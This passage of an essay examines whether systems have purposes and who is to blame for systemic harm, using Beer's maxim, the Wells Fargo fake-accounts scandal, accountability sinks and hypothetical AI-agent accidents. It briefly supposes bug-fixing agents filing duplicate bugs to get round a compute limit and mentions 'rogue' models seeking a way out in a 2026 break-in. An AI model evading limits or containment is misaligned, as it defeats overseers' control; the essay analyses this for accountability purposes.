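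The repaired claims are also better because they can be proved false. In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled many of his workers' pay to five dollars a day, largely because so many of them kept leaving. Someone who believes that the market wants cheap labour can always say that it wanted reliable labour on that occasion. But a claim that car makers with higher wages would go bankrupt would have been proved wrong, because Ford stayed in business.

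### Beer's maxim

Some people think we can infer a system's purpose from its results without looking for mechanisms. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He used it in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and often afterwards. In an address in Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than people's assumptions about good intentions.

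Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does makes sense as advice to a consultant, whose clients may keep defending a failing system by repeating what it is supposed to do. Beer's own examples are partly jokes. A car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that other parts of his car failed while he waited. The company might have been saving money on stock, but Beer called it a system for not supplying spare parts. He also decided that the purpose of the railways was to discourage him from travelling by train. He accepted that such examples might be absurd but thought they showed that observers attribute purposes to systems. Quality Digest quotes him as writing that a good observer bases this attribution on the system's actions. A purpose in this sense is much like an as-if goal, and two observers may reasonably choose different ones.

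Others use the maxim to draw conclusions about designers. *Systems* (2024), an essay on the technologist Anil Dash's website, recommends starting by assuming that a system was designed to produce exactly the effects it has. That may be a useful exercise, but someone who forgets that it is only an assumption will soon start looking for people who intended the system's harmful effects.

Scott Alexander attacked the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) in 2025, then answered his critics in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. He gives the example of a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients. If its purpose were to cure exactly that many, then in a year when it was on course to cure 70 per cent, it should welcome a plan to lower the figure by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. It would actually sack whoever proposed this, but would probably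 adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more people. The hypothesis that the hospital is trying to cure everyone predicts its behaviour better, even though it always fails to do so.

Alexander's second complaint is that systems have many effects, and people pick the one they like least as the system's purpose. One critic said that his government deliberately raised house prices to benefit owners. Alexander points out that owners who cared only about prices would welcome permission to build taller buildings, since this usually makes their land more valuable, yet many owners oppose it. Some want a quiet street, while other people want to protect open land or keep out richer newcomers. High prices result from all these motives together.

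Where one draws the boundary of the system also matters. According to Alexander, some groups in San Francisco build shelters for homeless people, and others fight the police when officers try to force people into them. Each group does what it claims to do, and their efforts partly cancel out. If we treat them all as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness, we will misunderstand both sides.

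The fullest reply is by Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He concedes the hospital example, because curing cancer is hard and even a perfectly organized hospital would lose patients. But he thinks the maxim works when a bad result comes from incentives that could be different. If a civil service's official purpose is to deliver rapid change but it rewards caution and slowness, Reddy would rather judge its purpose by the rewards. He also argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. A system's founders, present leaders and staff may all have different goals, and an average of them might be a goal that nobody has.

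Reddy is right that we usually learn more from rewards than from mission statements, but calling the result a purpose may not add anything. He says we understand the purpose of a bird's wings from what they do, although nobody designed them. But wings also cast shadows and carry parasites. We call flight their purpose because birds that flew well left more descendants. So the example depends on the kind of mechanism Elster asked for, not just on what wings do.

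Alexander's test has a weakness too, because what people do depends on what they believe as well as what they want. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis began making doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. About 11 per cent of the mothers died in 1846, and about 1 per cent in 1848. Many doctors elsewhere wanted their patients to live but rejected this cheap remedy for decades because they didn't believe their hands were the problem.

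One of Alexander's commenters, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested that it is better to ask whether the system would switch if it could get the good effect without the bad one. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but the people who run them would presumably buy clean buses if these cost the same and worked as well. Alexander likes the question but notices that people may answer it differently. If a charity could do just as much good without paying its chief executive, the donors and the board might be delighted, but the chief executive would not be. In that case, reporting who would switch is more informative than looking for a single purpose.

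Readers also told Alexander that the maxim was just another way of talking about Moloch. He replied that an arms race between two countries was a good example of Moloch, but that it would be odd to call the race the purpose of "the system of two countries". So even the writer who made Moloch famous doesn't think the result of a trap is its purpose, though he was willing to speak of purposes in undesigned systems with no people in them.

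### Rewriting a claim so that it can fail

A personified claim can still be a useful first guess. To turn it into something testable, one can work through these steps:

1. Replace the verb of wanting with a result that somebody can measure.
2. List the members of the system, including whoever or whatever hands out work and rewards.
3. Decide whether the claim is about a tendency, an as-if goal or a held goal.
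4. Name the mechanism, such as selection, copying or somebody's plan.
5. Choose a change to make, and write down beforehand what should happen if the claim is true and if it is false.

Suppose that a software company has 40 AI agents fixing bugs, and an engineer says that the swarm wants more computing power. She has noticed that the average cost of a fix rose from $2 to $2.60 in a month. Half of the agents started out making one attempt at each bug, for $1, and the other half made three attempts at once, for $3. A program called a scheduler assigns the bugs, and the agents leave one another tips in a shared file.

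So far the evidence supports only a tendency. It could be due to selection, with no agent changing its habits, if the scheduler gives more bugs to agents that finish quickly and those making three attempts now get 80 per cent of the bugs. It could also be due to copying, if the bugs are still shared evenly but 12 of the cheaper agents have read in the file that three attempts work better and have switched to three. Either would bring the average cost to exactly $2.60. If the engineer sets the scheduler to ignore speed and share the bugs evenly, the average should fall back to $2 in the case of selection and stay at $2.60 in the case of copying.

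To find out whether any agent has a goal that leads it to seek computing power, she could limit every bug to one attempt. If the cost drops to $1 and stays there, she has no evidence of such a goal. If some agents start filing the same bug three times under different names, they are working around the limit, but their only goal may still be to fix bugs. So she should also offer them a method that fixes bugs just as well with less computing. If they switch to it, they sought computing power only as a means of fixing bugs. If they keep filing duplicates, she has a reason to read their messages and find out which agent started it.

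## If the system did it, is anyone to blame?

People who ask how a harm came about usually also want to know whom to blame, and the answer that a system caused it can seem to excuse everyone. Alexander wrote that in a ruthless enough market, business practices are "set by Moloch" and nobody else has any choice. If that is true, a sweatshop owner has a very good excuse, and so does the head of a company racing to build dangerous AI.

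### Pressure and excuses

Alexander had a good reason for writing the line. He accepted that some capitalists are greedy, but thought competition forces the others to behave the same way. Suppose campaigners shame a sweatshop owner into selling his factory. The new owner has the same rivals and the same costs, so he will probably pay the same wages. Campaigners who blamed only greed could keep replacing owners and never ask for a minimum wage.

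That is a reason to change the pressure, but it doesn't show that the first owner did nothing wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job developing chemical weapons. If George turns it down, a more eager chemist will take it and make faster progress. Williams argued that this doesn't settle what George should do, because it matters that George himself would be making the weapons.

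"No choice" also tends to mean that the alternatives are expensive. Steve, on the polluted lake, can keep his filter running for $299 a month. If paying that would cost him his house, few people would blame him for switching the filter off, but they might if paying only meant buying a smaller boat. Some people also help create the pressure they later complain about, as car makers did when they lobbied for laws that suited them. And people under the same pressure don't all give in to it. A scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo shows how much these differences matter.

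### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

For years Wells Fargo told investors that it grew by selling each household more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. Two official records describe what went wrong. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, draws on 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted a long list of facts. The directors were not neutral, and *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) complained that they had largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal.

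Each year the leaders of the bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales targets for its regions, which passed them down to branches and individual bankers. People in the bank called the targets "50/50 plans", because the leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But bankers who admitted to cheating mostly blamed pressure from their managers and seldom mentioned the bonuses. Some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales.

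Bankers opened accounts without asking the customers, and some forged signatures. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. When the bank gave credit only for accounts with money in them, bankers moved money into new accounts from the customers' existing ones. Some also replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that the bank couldn't call them for a satisfaction survey.

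Nobody knows exactly how many accounts were unauthorized. The first official figure, in September 2016, was 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that customers might not have authorized. According to Fortune (2023), the bank later found that staff might have created 3.5 million bogus accounts. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* notes that these are estimates, and that lawyers for former executives have criticized the method behind them. The firmest number is the count of people the bank dismissed for sales misconduct, about 5,300 in roughly five years.

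### What grew without a plan

Much of this does look like a system gaming its own measure. The bank based each year's target on the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody used, so bankers had to open even more of them the next year to keep up. Managers promoted people who sold a lot, a form of selection that made successful cheats more likely to end up training others. Tricks also spread by copying, as when an East Coast manager used a misleading sales pitch learned on the West Coast.

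The strongest evidence for Alexander's view is that replacing people didn't help. Between 2011 and 2015, at least 30 per cent of the Community Bank's staff left every year. If everybody had been equally likely to leave, only about a sixth of the original staff would have remained after five years. Yet allegations of misconduct kept rising until late 2013. They fell after the bank slowed the growth of its targets, and the share of new accounts with money in them recovered from below 80 per cent in 2012 to more than 95 per cent by 2016. The bank had also begun to watch its staff more closely, so the change in targets may not explain all of the improvement.

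The fake accounts would be hard to explain as somebody's plan to deceive investors. Consultants to Wells Fargo's directors calculated that removing every suspect account would have lowered the published number of products per household, which averaged about six, by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The Department of Justice called the effect on this number substantial, but it also counted products that customers had agreed to and then never used. Unused accounts even cost the bank money. The bankers held the goal of meeting their quotas and keeping their jobs, and they found new ways to reach it when the rules changed. The bank as a whole tended to produce accounts that were no use to anyone.

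### What particular people decided

On the polluted lake, nobody decided that switching off a filter should be worth $299. At Wells Fargo, Matthew Raphaelson, the Community Bank's head of planning and finance, was responsible for the sales targets, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division from 2007 to 2016, approved them. Bankers were under real pressure, but it came from people who could have lowered the targets.

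Tolstedt and Raphaelson both knew that targets can lead to cheating. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, Tolstedt wrote that a bank that rewards its staff only for sales per day is "asking for trouble". In the same year, an internal investigator reported that cases of faked or manipulated sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. Raphaelson told the bank's chief risk officer in 2012 that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that low goals lower performance and high goals increase cheating.

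By then regional leaders were complaining that the targets were too high and encouraged useless sales. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, took the matter to the chief risk officer, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Under the same targets, Pam Conboy in Arizona took her region from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, and told a manager to think of the sales they would lose by insisting that every new account had money in it. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model for the others, though many regions didn't copy her methods.

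Stumpf defended the sales targets by blaming individuals. About 1 per cent of the Community Bank's staff lost their jobs each year for breaking the sales rules, and he took this to mean that the other 99 per cent were behaving well. After the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." Blaming employees instead of the system protected the targets and the people who set them, just as blaming Moloch might have done.

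Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's senior risk officer, still thinks 5,300 dismissals was not a large number. She told American Banker that every bank is a sales organization, and that the figure came to less than one person per branch per year. But the figure includes only the people the bank caught. Even if she is right that other banks had the same problem, there is no sign in the records that rivals would have put Wells Fargo out of business if it had lowered its sales targets. The bank abolished those targets in October 2016.

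### Who paid

Regulators imposed $185 million in penalties on Wells Fargo in September 2016, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017). In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion, about eight weeks of its 2019 profit, to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted conduct that amounted to falsifying bank records and identity theft, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it kept to the agreement for three years. The agreement didn't protect any individual.

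The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, pursued eleven former executives and collected more than $43 million from them (OCC, 2025). Most of this came from Stumpf and Tolstedt, who were also banned from banking (Banking Dive). The three executives who fought their cases the longest did much better.

| Executive | Job | Penalty ordered or agreed | Final penalty |
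|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | $17 million | $17 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Community Bank's risk officer | $10 million | $0 |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The bank also took back or cancelled about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $66 million of Tolstedt's. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge gave her three years of probation. Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role* reports that she was also fined $100,000. The judge thought prosecutors had singled her out, according to the headline of American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*.

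Almost everyone who lost a job over the fake accounts worked in a branch, so the people with the least control over the targets were the most likely to be dismissed because of them. The bankers deserved some blame for forging signatures, but the executives who kept the targets despite hearing for years about their effects deserved much more.

### Accountability sinks and ethics sinks

Organizations can make it hard to find anyone to blame. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement that does this an "accountability sink". For example, a passenger who has lost her seat on an overbooked flight complains to the attendant at the gate, who didn't make the policy, can't change it and has no way to pass the complaint on to whoever did. Davies's main concern is this lack of feedback, since an organization that gets no feedback from the people it harms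 has no reason to stop harming them.

His most memorable example is from 1999, when 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport without the right papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered the airline KLM to destroy them, and KLM's staff put them through a shredder. The airline apologized but said its staff had formally followed the rules. The people at the airport didn't think it was their place to object to rules whose writers presumably hadn't imagined this case.

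Wells Fargo had accountability sinks too. A false phone number stopped a customer from telling the bank that something was wrong. The Community Bank's leaders kept the total number of dismissals from the board, which learned it only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. Particular people created both obstacles, so finding an accountability sink is often a good way to start looking for someone to blame.

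Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar argument about government. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements that let responsibility disappear when officials work with AI systems of disputed moral status. Officials who follow the rules already carry little personal blame. In exchange, they give up much of their freedom to decide, and responsibility passes up a chain of people to someone voters can remove. The chain works because everyone in it has something to lose, such as a promotion or their liberty. An AI system doesn't respond to such penalties, so the chain breaks if officials treat the system as the decision-maker.

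Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes this inevitable. An ethics sink results from choices about the software and the office that uses it, and they want people to regard any design that allows one as plainly negligent. They propose keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that officials can check that the AI systems they use work correctly. They would also keep AI out of work where it would make a government less legitimate or less stable. In a benefits office, for example, a named official would answer for each refusal and could see why the software had recommended it. This would help only if the official had time to look, and someone who has to approve 400 refusals a day is in much the same position as the attendant at the gate.

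### "The AI decided"

Describing an AI as an independent agent may make it easier to overlook the people who built it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that phrases such as "the AI decided" spread responsibility thinly among the companies that develop, install and run a system. If people discuss a self-driving car's poor judgement after a crash, they may forget to ask who tested the car. Freire and colleagues cite an experimental study by Petersen and Almor, which found that how people divided responsibility between an AI and its creators depended on whether the AI was described as an agent or an instrument.

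Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that talk of autonomous AI provides a scapegoat and suits the companies selling AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from the companies' decisions. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents presented security failures at OpenAI as unpredictable quirks of its models, when people should have been asking ordinary questions about cybersecurity and product safety.

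Luccioni and LaCroix are right about which questions to ask, but calling OpenAI's models agents doesn't prevent anyone from asking them. If a dog finds a gap in a broken fence by itself and bites a child, the owner is still to blame for the fence. Calling the models tools could even be misleading, because a company that expects its software to look for a way out has more reason to contain it. Luccioni and LaCroix also don't show that any court or regulator went easier on OpenAI because of how people described its models.

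### When nobody's fault is big enough

Some philosophers think that looking only for guilty individuals lets too much go unpunished. In a 2007 article, "Responsibility Incorporated", Philip Pettit discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain assumed they were shut. Managers on land had dismissed requests for a warning light. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter case against it collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to find a senior person who was guilty of the crime.

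Each of these people made an ordinary mistake, and their combined blame seems too little for 193 deaths. Pettit concluded that the company should also answer for the disaster, since it could have organized its work so that one sleeping man couldn't sink a ship. His conclusion relies on the view that a well-organized company can be a group agent. Holding the company responsible also gives its members a reason to reorganize it. In 2007 Parliament made it possible to convict a company of manslaughter for the way its senior managers organized its activities.

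Individual and organizational blame can work together, but one can also crowd out the other. Wells Fargo's shareholders, most of whom had never heard of the sales targets, bore the cost of the $3 billion. Executives who expect the company to pay may worry less about what they approve. The bank's insurance also covered the legal bills of Russ Anderson and the two auditors, probably tens of millions of dollars. A large fine on the company can become an accountability sink if prosecutors and the public don't go on to hold individuals responsible.

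### Three agents and a power cut

An accident involving several companies' AI agents would be harder to deal with. Imagine a man who needs an electric machine to help him breathe. His electricity supplier has just changed its account number, so his bank's AI agent blocks the monthly payment as a possible fraud. The supplier's agent sends him several warnings, but his phone company's AI assistant mistakes them for a scam and hides them. The supplier's agent receives neither money nor a reply, so it cuts off his power, and he ends up in hospital.

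Someone looking for individuals to blame would ask the same questions as the investigators at Wells Fargo. Who allowed the supplier's agent to cut off a customer without a person ringing him first? Had anyone complained about similar cases, and who read the complaints? If a manager knew of ten earlier mistakes and left the setting alone, much of the blame is hers. But if nothing like this had happened before, and each company's engineers had made a reasonable choice, the individual faults are small, as they were on the ferry.

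Pettit's solution only partly works here. Each of the three companies can answer for what its own agent did, but the three agents together aren't a group agent, since they have no shared procedure for making decisions. They also have no money to pay a fine, and nobody could have reorganized all three. If we say that "the network" harmed the man, we blame something that can't compensate him or do better next time.

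A court could divide the blame among the companies, but an equal division might not prevent the next accident. Suppose any one of the three could prevent it by having a person check each case, at $3 per check. Without a check, each case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $60,000 of harm, so a check prevents an average of $6 of harm. But if each company has to pay a third of the damages, a check saves the company that makes it only $2, so none of them will pay for one. They would all do better to share the cost of a single check at $1 each, so this is a small multipolar trap.

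If the supplier alone had to pay the full $60,000, it would spend $3 to save $6. The supplier is a sensible choice to hold liable because its agent takes the most dangerous step and it can easily keep a list of customers who depend on medical equipment. Giving one coder responsibility for safety similarly helped teams of AI agents by overcoming the diffusion of responsibility. But the bank and the phone company would then have less reason to fix their filters. To address this, a court could let the supplier recover some of the money from either company if that company had ignored a known fault.
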